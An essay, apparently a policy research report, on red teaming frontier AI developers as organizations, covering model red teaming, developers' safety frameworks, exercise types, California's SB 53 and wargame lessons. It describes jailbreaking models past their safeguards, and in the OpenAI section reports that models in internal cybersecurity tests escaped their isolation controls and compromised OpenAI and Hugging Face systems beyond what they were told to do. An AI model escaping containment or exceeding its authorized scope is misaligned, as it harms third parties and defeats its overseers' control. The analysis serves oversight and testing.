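# Red teaming frontier AI developers as organizations

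## What does it mean to red team an organization instead of a model?

Red teaming means looking for weaknesses by acting as an adversary. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, mostly do model red teaming, in which testers try to bypass a model's safeguards or make it produce harmful output or reveal a dangerous capability. Organizational red teaming applies the same adversarial method to the company's people, procedures and controls.

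Over six months in 2023, the AI developer Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts who tested whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic taught the experts to jailbreak the model, or talk it out of its safeguards, and gave them an interface without the monitoring that runs on its public products. The experts found that the model sometimes gave accurate, detailed answers at an expert's level, though not often in most areas. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes the case in *What is Red Teaming?* (2023).

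An organizational red team would start where those experts finished, because a company can still ship a model after a model red team has done flawless work. Suppose the experts' finding is alarming and the release is nine days away. The organizational red team would test whether the evaluator who wrote up the finding knows whom to tell, whether the finding is still clear after two managers have summarized it, whether it reaches the person who can stop the release in time, and whether that person stops it. Testers could plant a fabricated bad result, with a few senior people in on the secret, and follow it through the company. Anthropic was also setting up a process for disclosing national security risks to other laboratories and relevant bodies, but the case study includes no trial of it.

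### How the term came to mean testing models

The "red" in "red team" comes from war games. In Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game of the Prussian army in the early nineteenth century, blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). By the 1960s the US military was formally using "red team" for teams that modelled Soviet behaviour (Feffer and colleagues, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, 2024). Such teams often attacked judgements rather than fortifications. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) likens them to the Devil's Advocate, the church official who looked for holes in the case for a proposed saint. After the intelligence failures of the early 2000s, the US Army opened a school at Fort Leavenworth that taught officers to challenge assumptions and argue the contrary case.

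Computer security took up the idea in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators attack its classified systems as an enemy would. By the 2000s, security red teams were also walking into buildings and tricking staff, a technique known as social engineering. In its glossary entry *red team*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) still describes the group as emulating an adversary's attack "against an enterprise's security posture", so the target is the enterprise. A tester who phones the help desk and talks a clerk into resetting a password has tested an organization, even if no software failed.

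In AI, the term came to cover more kinds of testing but a narrower target. In October 2023 the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined AI red teaming as structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities "in an AI system". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out in *AI hacking in the White House's executive order* that this went beyond the traditional meaning, since the flaws need not concern security and the testers need not mount an attack. Axios likewise reported in *What Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking for AI safety leaves out* (2023) that the AI sense had come to include any program in which users test which prompts produce bad outputs. But the order defined an AI system as software, hardware or data that uses AI, so the enterprise was no longer the target. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, yet NIST keeps the narrower target in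 its separate glossary entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming*.

The Frontier Model Forum's 2023 definition falls between the two. It covers "infrastructural threats" alongside harmful capabilities and outputs, and the Forum adds that testers often examine data and infrastructure as well as model outputs. But all four of its case studies are tests of models or products. Besides Anthropic's work with biologists, Microsoft had more than 50 specialists test its Bing chatbot in weekly rounds, OpenAI recruited 41 outside experts to probe GPT-4, and Google DeepMind used one language model to write questions for another and found about 500,000 that drew offensive replies. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes a campaign in which the company hosts the test by choosing the testers, deciding which version of the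 model they get, giving them instructions and an interface, and then turning their findings into evaluations.

Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming should widen again. They say it began as a way of questioning a whole plan before anyone carried it out, and that AI companies have reduced it to looking for flaws in systems they have already built. They want red teams to examine every stage of a system's life, from the first proposal to retirement, along with the incentives and governance around it. Two of their examples directly concern how a developer operates. Monitoring tools often raise so many false alarms that staff stop checking them, and response procedures written for ordinary computer failures may not suit an AI failure, where it can take an expert to tell whether the cause is an attack, a reliability fault or a safety problem.

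The historical half of this argument is sound, and security red teams show that testing a whole organization is an established practice. The proposal itself is harder to assess because Majumdar and colleagues haven't tried their framework on a company, and they concede that methods from computer security may not carry over. They also broaden the term to cover a collaborative exercise in critical thinking that lawyers and managers can join, which makes it hard to tell red teaming from a productive meeting. A narrower definition of organizational red teaming keeps the adversary and requires an observable result. Janssen (2026), in *From Battlefield to Boardroom*, describes a close equivalent called governance red teaming, which tests whether oversight structures function under adversarial conditions, but it is also one consultant's category without a track record as a method.

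### Four processes that can fail on paper-perfect terms

Some direct evidence suggests that the organization affects even the testing of models. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who red team generative AI or work close to those who do, at technology companies, specialist firms, universities and government projects. They conclude that resistance and inertia inside organizations made the testing less effective. The sample is small, and the interviews don't provide evidence about stolen weights or slow incident response. Ren and colleagues also use a term from organizational theory, policy-practice decoupling, for when a company adopts a safety policy without the practice to match, which can happen without anyone forging a record.

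At a frontier developer, four processes stand between a danger and the people who could prevent the harm. The failures below are illustrations, not reports from a particular company.

- Weight access covers who can read or copy the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model; whoever copies them has the model. The list of approved people can be accurate while a forgotten backup or a shared account gives others a way in.
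- Evaluation sign-off is the decision, by named people, that test results justify training, using or releasing a model. Every signature can be in place although the signers read a summary that left out the worst result.
- Internal reporting is the route by which a worried employee's concern reaches someone able to act on it. A company can publish a policy and staff a hotline, and the employees who know most may still keep quiet because they expect their own manager to read the report.
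- Incident escalation means passing a problem upward until it reaches someone with authority to act, for example to halt a training run. The contact list can be current and the engineer on duty can follow the instructions exactly, while the person at the top of the list sleeps through the message.

AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, now do part of a developer's own work, such as writing code and running experiments. An agent may hold credentials for the storage that holds the model weights, draft the summary that the signers read, or sort the alerts before a human sees any of them. Agents are therefore part of the organization under test, and a test that follows only the humans will miss some of the handovers. Majumdar and colleagues discuss agents as products, and recommend that red teams map how agents interact with people, with other agents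 and with their surroundings. The same mapping would be useful inside the developer. If a test is meant to be secret, an agent that can search the company's documents and calendars may come across the plan.

### Exercises and audits

An audit checks that a procedure exists and that people followed it, while an exercise checks whether the procedure works when people are short of time or information, or face someone who wants it to fail. *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), the US Federal Emergency Management Agency's manual for emergency planners, gives a sample objective in which the staff of an imaginary city must receive, prepare and send out a public alert about a chemical spill within 15 minutes of the first notice, as the city's emergency plan requires. An auditor could read the plan, confirm that someone approved it and check past alerts against it, but it would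 take a timed exercise to learn whether tonight's shift can meet the 15-minute limit.

Audits cover more than red team exercises do. An auditor can sample a year of access approvals, whereas an exercise follows one path on one day, and passing shows only that those testers didn't defeat the safeguards on that path. A failure is more informative, because if a manager overlooks a planted result in their inbox, they can overlook a real one too, however good the paperwork is.

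### The forms an exercise can take

FEMA divides exercises by whether people talk or act. Planners should have staff discuss a new policy to review it, and have them carry it out to test whether they can.

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which staff say what they would do as a scenario unfolds. FEMA advises reminding participants that the setting is no-fault. This encourages candour, but it also means that staff don't have to show that, for example, the backup contact answers the phone. In a drill, staff carry out a procedure, such as revoking an engineer's access or halting a job, and evaluators compare the result with a set standard. A wargame has opposing players whose decisions change what happens next, though FEMA's wider category of "game" also includes play without an opponent. A live test is an authorized attempt to compromise real systems, sites or staff, usually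 without warning the defenders.

| Form | What it touches | Who knows about it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Plans, and what staff believe about them; no real systems | Everyone taking part | Gaps in a plan, or two people who each think the other decides |
| Drill | A real procedure and the tools it needs | Usually everyone taking part | Whether staff can do the task, and how long they take |
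| Wargame | Decisions in a simulated situation | All the players, though each side may hide its intentions | How a plan fares once an opponent adapts to it |
| Live test | Real systems, sites or staff | The organizers, the testers and a few people who must approve or oversee it | Whether defenders notice and respond on an ordinary day |

The most detailed public rules for live tests come from finance. *Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (European Commission, 2025) sets out how large banks and other financial firms must test themselves against simulated attackers on the systems they actually run. It calls for testers to simulate a full attack on the firm, including its people and processes, over at least 12 weeks, whereas conventional penetration tests often look for technical weaknesses in a single system. The defenders must not know about the test, because staff who expected one would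 be more alert than usual and the result would reflect only their best behaviour.

Secrecy of this kind requires a control team, the few people who know about the exercise, run it and can stop it. The Commission wants this team to be as small as possible, but senior enough to have access to the firm's management board. If defenders detect the testers and start a real incident response, the control team must be told and, where necessary, contain the escalation. An AI developer that wanted to test escalation itself would have to adapt this rule, because a control team that stepped in at the first alarm would cut off the behaviour it wanted to observe. The team would have to decide beforehand how far up the company the alarm may go.

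Organizers steer an exercise with injects, new pieces of information that they give to participants during it. In FEMA's larger exercises, controllers work from a timeline that pairs these scripted events with the actions they expect in response. In an exercise about a suspected theft of weights, organizers might tell participants at minute 40 that the head of security is on a flight. This inject would test whether anyone else believes they have the authority to cut off access.

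Testers also need rules of engagement, which are written limits on what they may do, to whom, and when they must stop. These rules protect the testers too. Under NIST's entry *Rules of Engagement (ROE)*, they are set before a security test begins and authorize the team to carry out defined activities without asking again each time. The Commission's rules for finance forbid testers from, among other things, destroying equipment without authorization, entering systems outside the agreed scope, or deliberately interrupting critical services. Such limits are reasonable because a test on live systems can crash them or expose data even when everyone follows the rules. A frontier developer would have to add its own limits. Testers should not open a real employee's confidential report to check whether the reporting channel leaks, or put the actual model weights at risk to prove that a thief could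 reach them.

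## What have AI developers committed to test, and what does the law require?

A safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and managing severe risks from its models. In it, the developer can promise to have a procedure, review it, rehearse it, have someone attack it, or publish the result. These promises differ greatly in strength. A company can keep a promise to have an incident plan just by writing one. Rehearsing the plan requires staff to act it out or at least talk it through, and having it attacked requires someone to try to make it fail. Publication is a separate matter, since a company can publish a gentle review and withhold the results of a harsh test.

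Anthropic and OpenAI promise procedures and reviews, but neither promises to rehearse its response to an incident. The table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) with two OpenAI documents that apply at the same time. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains OpenAI's own rules for the most severe risks, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets its legal duties.

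| Promise | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Have a procedure | Named executives approve risk assessments; staff can report breaches of the policy | Leadership decides on releases after advice from an internal group; staff can report breaches; incident plans exist |
| Review it | Regular internal review; outside review of procedural compliance about once a year | Assessment of the legal framework at least every 12 months; outside audits of security controls |
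| Rehearse it | No promise | No current promise; OpenAI planned yearly safety drills in 2023 and deprioritized them in 2025 |
| Have it attacked | Red teaming of model safeguards and of the methods for auditing models | Red teaming of safeguards, and of corporate, research and product systems |
| Publish the result | Risk Reports every three to six months; no promise to publish the outside procedural review | Summaries of model evaluations and of security findings |

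"No promise" means only that the company has not bound itself in these documents. Either company may hold exercises anyway.

### Anthropic promises reviews

Some parts of Anthropic's policy bind the company more than others. The strictest measures are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following them alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. It publishes goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades itself on them, but describes them as "not hard commitments". Its firmer commitments concern eight governance measures and the Risk Reports, in which it explains how dangerous its models are and why it thinks the benefits justify the risk.

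Under those measures, Anthropic will keep a Responsible Scaling Officer in charge of the policy, have the board approve any changes to it, and regularly brief the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. It will share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, run a channel for reports of noncompliance, and not use non-disparagement agreements to suppress safety concerns. It will also regularly review its own implementation of the policy and hire a third party about once a year to check that it followed the main procedures, but none of the eight measures is an incident exercise or drill.

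The third-party review comes closest to a test, but Anthropic limits it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". For example, internal experts draft a Risk Report, and colleagues look for weak methods and gaps in the analysis. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve the report and decide whether development or release can go ahead. Afterwards the board and the trust receive the report, the decision and the internal feedback. A reviewer can confirm from the records that all of this happened, but not whether the two approvers would have noticed if someone had left the worst test result out of the draft.

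Anthropic also wants outside experts to criticize its Risk Reports in public. The reviewers must know how dangerous-capability evaluations can mislead, must have no financial interest in the company, and should not depend on its approval for their income. They would see almost everything in the report and would be free to publish concerns about Anthropic's conduct during the review. This is a serious check on a report's argument, but Anthropic has to arrange a full review only when the report covers a model that passes Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information outsiders would need to judge the risk. The trust can request a review in other cases. Reviewers start from what the company wrote down, so they too could miss a result that was lost before anyone drafted the report.

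Anthropic promises to disclose some failures. If a Risk Report describes a safeguard, the company must either keep to that description or report noteworthy deviations, usually in the next report. It must also discuss missed roadmap goals. In April 2026 it announced that it had met two roadmap goals, including one to launch several ambitious security research projects. Readers can follow the company's progress through these self-assessments, but they depend on Anthropic to discover its own deviations.

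The adversarial testing Anthropic plans in the policy mostly targets its models. Anthropic wants its internal red team to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programme. It also plans to use red teaming to test its methods for auditing models for misaligned behaviour. It comes closer to testing the organization with its goal of logging all critical AI development activity and having AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. A red team could test this monitoring by having a trusted employee act like a thief, but Anthropic does not promise this in the policy.

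In October 2024, Anthropic published plans for the security measures it would need for more dangerous models, and these remain on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). The company intended to work with outside red teams that would simulate attacks by insiders and through compromised software suppliers. It also planned to set out fake model weights as bait for intruders and have testers test its physical security. These plans would cover much of an organizational red teaming programme, but Anthropic called them non-binding, so it could drop any of them without breaking a commitment.

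In May 2025 Anthropic also narrowed the range of attackers that its defences had to stop. Version 2.2 of its policy excluded all sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 Security Standard, a stricter set of protections. Previously, the policy had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under the influence of a state. Anthropic reasoned that the biological and chemical threats in question involved large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft, so the few employees who might be able to steal the weights added little risk. That may be right for those threats, but a red team could now play a sophisticated insider and reach the weights without showing that Anthropic had fallen short of its standard.

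The 2026 policy has a much tougher aim for models that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that developers at this stage restrict or monitor everyone, including the chief executive, so that even a malicious insider with maximal access gains little help in causing a catastrophe. This is one of the industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic does not promise to follow alone.

Version 2.2 also promised internal procedures for incident scenarios, but the eight governance measures in version 3.4 include no equivalent. The changelog is little help in tracing the change, because Anthropic's entry for version 3.0 (February 2026) describes that version only as a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to a separate explanation.

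### What happened to OpenAI's safety drills

OpenAI once planned to hold regular "safety drills". The beta version of its Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023) put its Preparedness team in charge of them. The drills were meant to prepare the company for fast-moving emergencies by giving staff "muscle memory" for the right default response. OpenAI also wanted to work out how to stress-test that response against the pressures of its own business and culture. This is close to organizational red teaming, since such a drill could show whether, for instance, an approaching launch date makes managers slower to halt a training run.

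The wording was weak, though. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff from across the company, would call for drills "at a recommended minimum yearly basis". OpenAI's leadership would decide, and the board could overrule them. The company did not say who would take part, what would count as a failure, or who would see the results.

Version 2, of April 2025, lists "Deprioritize safety drills" as the tenth of its changes and no longer sets a yearly frequency for them. OpenAI said it would instead continuously red team its safeguards and assess how well they work, which it described as a more durable approach.

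This argument has some merit, because a yearly drill tests a safeguard at one point in time, and the safeguard can decay before the next drill. Also, some of the assessments OpenAI suggests in version 2 measure people as well as software. They cover how quickly human monitors detect and act on misuse, how long the company takes to fix a known jailbreak, and whether staff understand an automated warning and act on it before significant harm occurs. But OpenAI offers these as illustrations and warns against treating them as a definitive checklist.

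They also leave out the decisions at the top of the company. In version 2, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or a delegate decides, and can do so without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Drills could have tested whether the chief executive would delay a launch on the group's advice and, if not, how soon the board would hear about it. Continuous testing of safeguards, such as attacks on a filter, does not reveal either.

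In the same revision, OpenAI loosened its promise of outside checks on its evaluations. In 2023 it said that qualified, independent third parties would audit its evaluations by reproducing the findings or reviewing the methods, but it did not say how often. Under version 2, it will bring in third parties to evaluate a model's capabilities if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". The later wording may be more realistic, since few organizations can do this work, but it lets OpenAI decide when its own models need outside testing.

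The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI replied that the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

By then OpenAI had other reasons to revisit its Preparedness Framework. During internal cybersecurity tests, its models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests but had not told them to attack Hugging Face, according to its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals from October 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

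The new version was slow to arrive. In *Path to Astra* (September 1), OpenAI still used the existing framework to class its Astra model as having a Critical level of cybersecurity capability. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28), it wrote that it was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18) is an overview of existing safeguards with a section on incident response, and OpenAI did not present it as the revised framework.

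Under version 2, OpenAI must halt further development of a model with Critical capabilities until it has specified safeguards and security controls that are good enough for that level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company responded in August to preliminary evidence that Astra might be such a model. It had paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many other Astra workloads were waiting to move to more secure systems.

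This is better evidence than a policy document because it shows that OpenAI can stop valuable work once its leaders agree to. It is less informative about how the company would handle a sudden emergency. A drill could show whether the staff on duty can stop a run within an hour, at night, while leaders are still arguing about whether the alarm is real.

### Attacks on OpenAI's systems

OpenAI makes stronger promises about computer security. For any model that reaches its High capability level, one step below Critical, version 2 commits OpenAI to red team its corporate, research and product systems. It also commits OpenAI to have third parties audit its security controls and to publish summaries of findings and fixes. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI states that it validates its controls through red teaming and penetration testing. Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has red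 teamed its research environments and is investing in automated tests in which its own models continuously simulate attacks on those environments.

Such testing can cover much of the path to the model weights. But the wording doesn't specify how often red teams attack, whether they may deceive staff, whether the defenders know about the test, or whether the storage that holds the weights is in scope. A week-long test of one internal website and a three-month campaign against the whole company could both count as red teaming. The European Commission's rules for live tests at large banks are much more specific. They set a minimum length and require secrecy.

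OpenAI's promises about incident response are weaker. It has separate plans for AI safety and cybersecurity incidents, and in the Frontier Governance Framework it outlines how staff detect, investigate and report a problem. It may hold a retrospective after an incident "if needed", but it doesn't mention rehearsing beforehand.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must describe, among other things, how they assess catastrophic risks, use third parties in those assessments, protect unreleased model weights, respond to critical safety incidents, and make sure the organization puts the framework into practice. These duties touch on most of what an organizational red team would want to test. But the law requires a description of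 each process, and a developer can describe its incident response without ever having tried it. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish their safety protocols.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter goes further on security testing than California's law, because signatories are expected to seek assurance that their security measures work, such as through outside review and red teaming. This commitment is still far less detailed than the EU's rules for banks, and it concerns security more than how developers sign off evaluations or handle a worried employee's report.

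OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the baseline requirements of both the Californian law and the EU code, so it shows what one developer believes is enough to satisfy them. It covers smaller disasters than the company's Preparedness Framework does. A severe harm can be a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework sets the bar at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI promises to assess the Frontier Governance Framework at least once every 12 months and, for the EU code, to draw up a remediation plan if it finds it has not kept its commitments. It doesn't promise that the yearly review will include an exercise. For EU purposes the published document is only a summary of the full framework, so OpenAI may have made more detailed commitments that the public cannot see.

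Anthropic also separates legal compliance from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. It says that it wants to keep the policy focused on the most important measures, and that it addresses the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in other documents.

SB 53 may discourage developers from making precise promises. California can fine a developer for failing to follow its own published framework, but the developer largely chooses what to promise in it. A developer that commits to two unannounced exercises a year and holds only one has broken the law, while a competitor that promised none has not. A lawyer would therefore advise both companies to write "regularly" instead of giving a number. Regulators could remove this incentive to be vague by setting a minimum that applies to every developer, as the EU has done for banks. In October 2026, OpenAI asked governments to require frontier developers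 to secure the systems they control.

### The argument over flexible wording

Developers defend loose wording by saying they cannot know in advance what they will need. Anthropic's earlier policies listed the controls required at each level of danger. Anthropic now considers such lists "overly rigid" for future models, and prefers to state what a developer should be able to argue about the risk and the attackers it must stop.

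Anthropic's experience gives some support to this. The first version of its policy required it to evaluate its models every three months, and it found that teams were putting frequent evaluations ahead of thorough ones. One round finished three days late. Anthropic says the extra time produced better evaluations, and it extended the interval to six months. In the same review, in October 2024, it disclosed that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and that tests in one area were not designed to provide the safety margin the policy called for. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It concluded, among other things, that its policies needed more flexibility and that it had to get better at tracking its own compliance.

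The late evaluation is also a good argument for precise wording. Anthropic could discover and disclose the three-day delay because its policy contained a deadline. An internal review that is due "regularly" has no due date from which to measure a delay. Anthropic concedes part of the problem with vague wording in its current policy, which accepts that developers may have very different ideas of what counts as good risk assessment.

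AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raises a similar objection to OpenAI's wording. It judges version 2 of the framework clearly better than the previous version, and praises its attention to the risk that a misaligned model causes harm inside the company. But OpenAI generally did not state how confident it had to be that a safeguard worked, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". A company can hardly break a promise of "sufficient" safeguards if it also decides what is sufficient.

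The case for flexible commitments is strongest for evaluations and technical safeguards, where new research can make a method obsolete in months. It is much weaker for exercises. A developer can promise that once a year, staff who have not seen the scenario will try to stop a training run, and that it will publish whether they succeeded. It doesn't need to predict next year's models to promise this, because it can choose the scenario later. Published failures can help an attacker, and a company that must report its results may set itself an easy exercise. To reduce these risks, a developer could withhold the technical details and let an outsider choose the scenario.

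OpenAI has written one rule specific enough to test. Under the monitoring system it described in August 2026, a likely breach of a critical security boundary sends an urgent alert to its safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. An outsider with access to the logs could check how often the teams have met that limit, and a drill with a fabricated alert could test whether they would meet it now.

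## What can military wargaming teach about testing an organization?

A drill with a fake alert can show whether staff meet a 30-minute limit, but a real intruder may know about the limit and plan around it. Armed forces have used wargames since the 1820s to find out how an organization copes with an enemy who adapts. Some games changed real plans, and in at least one the organizers overrode the most interesting result.

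### How a wargame works

Wargame designers start with a purpose. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) distinguishes games that give commanders practice in making decisions from games that provide information for a real decision. A game can do some of both, but it works better when designers choose one as the main aim. Players in a practice game should be able to recover from a mistake and carry on, while in a test the mistake is a finding to record. A game can address a question as narrow as who at an AI developer would cut off access if someone began copying its model weights at night, and how long that would take.

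A wargame's scenario describes the events that lead up to the first move. It needs enough detail, such as which alerts turned out to be false that week and who is on holiday, for people to act as they would at work. The scenario also limits what the organizers can conclude, because people may behave differently in another one. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, counts this limit among the main weaknesses of wargames as research.

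Players should know only what they would know in the real situation. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a large US military exercise, organizers kept the true positions of US forces off the opposing commander's screens. The commander also hid his plans from the ambassador who played his political superior, and later learned that the ambassador had hidden his own aims from him. In the developer's game, the security lead would see the alerts but not the thief's plan, and the company's lawyer would know only what the security lead had passed on.

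The opponent must be free to choose how to respond to the defenders. If the defenders close one account, a thief can switch to another or wait for the night shift to end. A fixed list of injects (scripted events) doesn't allow this, because the organizers wrote it before they knew what the defenders would do.

Someone must then decide what each move achieves. Wargamers call this adjudication. Throughout the game, staff record the moves and the players' reasons for them. In the debrief, the two sides compare what they believed during the game with what was actually happening. The organizers analyse the record and report to the sponsor, who does not have to act on their findings.

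### Experts or rules

Suppose the defenders disable the thief's account, and the players need to know whether this stops the copying. Under rigid adjudication, an umpire applies a rule. For example, a table might give the defenders a 70% chance of stopping the copy within ten minutes, and the umpire would roll dice. Under free adjudication, an expert considers the situation and decides. In *Wargaming*, Mouat (2025) places free Kriegsspiel towards the creative end of a spectrum of games and rigid Kriegsspiel towards the analytical end.

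Rigid rules let organizers compare teams, because each team can face the same odds. But the rules cover only what the designer thought of. If a player phones the cloud provider and asks it to shut down the storage, there may be no rule for what happens next. An expert adjudicator can decide the outcome, but another expert might decide differently, and the players may never learn why. Tecott points out that adjudicators often work in a hurry and out of sight, and sometimes push a game in the direction they want without acknowledging "their thumb on the scale".

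Adjudication is harder inside a company because the person with the most expertise may also have the most to lose. Mouat includes "Senior Officer Present" in a list of adjudication methods. The equivalent at a developer would be a head of security ruling that they would have answered the phone themselves. Mouat also lists politics, morale and cyber operations among the matters where human nature or a lack of data counts for more than measurable odds. Adjudicators likewise have no table of odds for whether a tired engineer would defy a manager.

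Organizers can replace some of these judgements with measurements. They can ring the phone, or have the engineer try to revoke a test account's access to a dummy file. For the remaining judgements, an umpire could write down a range of plausible outcomes before play begins and give a reason for each ruling. Others could then challenge the rulings, which might still be wrong.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

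Millennium Challenge combined live troops with computer simulations to assess rapid decisive operations, a new US approach to war. It involved more than 13,500 personnel and cost $250 million. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red, the opposing force. His critical report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), stayed secret until the Pentagon declassified part of it in 2024, eleven years after a researcher requested it (National Security Archive, 2024).

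Blue, the US side, sent Red an ultimatum that expired on 27 July. Van Riper concluded that Blue would attack no matter what he did, so Red struck first with missiles, aircraft and ships. Blue had some warning. In its 15 July assessment, it noted that Red seemed to be training for near-simultaneous strikes on a valuable US unit. On 26 July, Red rehearsed with about two thirds of the aircraft it planned to use, and Van Riper saw no reaction from Blue.

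A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare assessed the damage and judged that Blue had lost major warships and amphibious ships. The exercise's controllers ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. A fault in the linked simulations had kept Blue from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft, but when the officer removed every hit by those missiles, the list of losses shrank by only one ship. According to Van Riper, the controllers had worked backwards from the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF [joint task force] to continue the exercise".

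The organizers had a good reason to continue the exercise. General William Kernan, who led the command that ran it, defended it at a press briefing, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He said the opposing force was "freethinking" but "not unconstrained". Live troops were waiting to take part, and the armed services could spare some of their equipment only briefly because they needed it for real operations. Sending thousands of people home after the first battle would have wasted most of the training.

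Besides restoring the fleet, the controllers dictated some of Red's moves. From 29 July, the exercise director sent instructions to Red through Van Riper's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper. Red had to switch on air-defence radars so that Blue could find and strike them. When Blue could not assemble enough force to take four islands, the controllers had Red's troops on two of them surrender. Blue also failed to locate Red's commander in the simulation, so the controllers scripted his position every day until Blue killed him, as planned, on 9 August.

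Van Riper had an interest in the dispute, since he commanded the side that the controllers overruled. Still, he reproduced several of the controllers' messages, and Kernan did not deny the constraints. The two men disagreed about what the exercise could still prove. Van Riper thought it had some value as training but none as a test of the new concepts, because Blue had not faced an enemy who could win. In its *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, US Joint Forces Command called the exercise "the most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date".

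Van Riper has the better argument about the scripted battles, because defeating an enemy that has been told to surrender does not show that a concept works. However, Kernan told reporters that only two of the four main concepts were going forward and that the other two needed more work, so the command did not declare everything a success.

An AI developer could easily face the same choice. If its testers reach a set of decoy weights on the first morning of a two-week exercise, managers will want to reset and use the remaining days. They can do this honestly if the organizers agreed in advance to keep the first result and someone logs each later instruction to the testers. The organizers can then report the first morning as a test and the rest as practice.

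### What is known about Proud Prophet

In Millennium Challenge, serving officers rehearsed a future war. Proud Prophet, a secret 1983 US game about nuclear war with the Soviet Union, is famous because the people who would have made the decisions supposedly played it themselves. In the usual story, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, secretly took part. A simulated limited use of nuclear weapons escalated until half a billion people were dead, and the experience turned Weinberger against the strategies he had been considering.

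The evidence for the details is weaker than the story's fame suggests. The Pentagon declassified an after-action report in 2012, so there is no doubt that the game took place. An anonymous web page, *Proud Prophet*, presents the death toll as a quotation from that report, but the wording closely follows a passage in *The Second Nuclear Age*, a book by the political scientist Paul Bracken published in 2012, 29 years after the game. The page also states that Weinberger authorized 11 nuclear artillery rounds and that the game profoundly changed his views. Confirming the number of rounds would require a record of his moves. His later decisions or papers might show that his views changed, but other events of the 1980s could have caused the change.

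Using real decision-makers is still a sound idea. If a developer's chief executive plays their own role, nobody has to guess how a stand-in differs from the real person. The chief executive may, however, act more cautiously than usual because colleagues are watching. Having more senior players also makes it more tempting for others to retell the game as a simple story with a moral. A dated record of who decided what would prevent some of this retelling.

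### One game is one observation

Passing one test is weak evidence that a process is reliable. A process that fails half the time has an even chance of passing once, but would pass five independent tests in a row only about once in 32 attempts.

A bigger game doesn't solve this. In May 2022, staff of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, watched a naval logistics game with more than 200 participants. All the participants were reacting to the same events, and an early decision could affect everything that followed, so the game counts as only one observation for estimating how often something happens. The Navy had planned it as the second in a series of three. Defence officials told GAO, for *Defense Analysis* (2023), that nobody should justify a major decision with a single wargame, and that wargames do not predict the future.

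Political scientists have tried to get firmer evidence from wargames by running them as experiments, in which they vary one feature between games and compare what the players do. In *Wargaming for International Relations research*, Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022) argue that wargames have high ecological validity, meaning that people behave in them much as they would in real life. Unlike survey respondents, players interact with each other and face the consequences of their choices. They are also more immersed and more likely to resemble real decision-makers.

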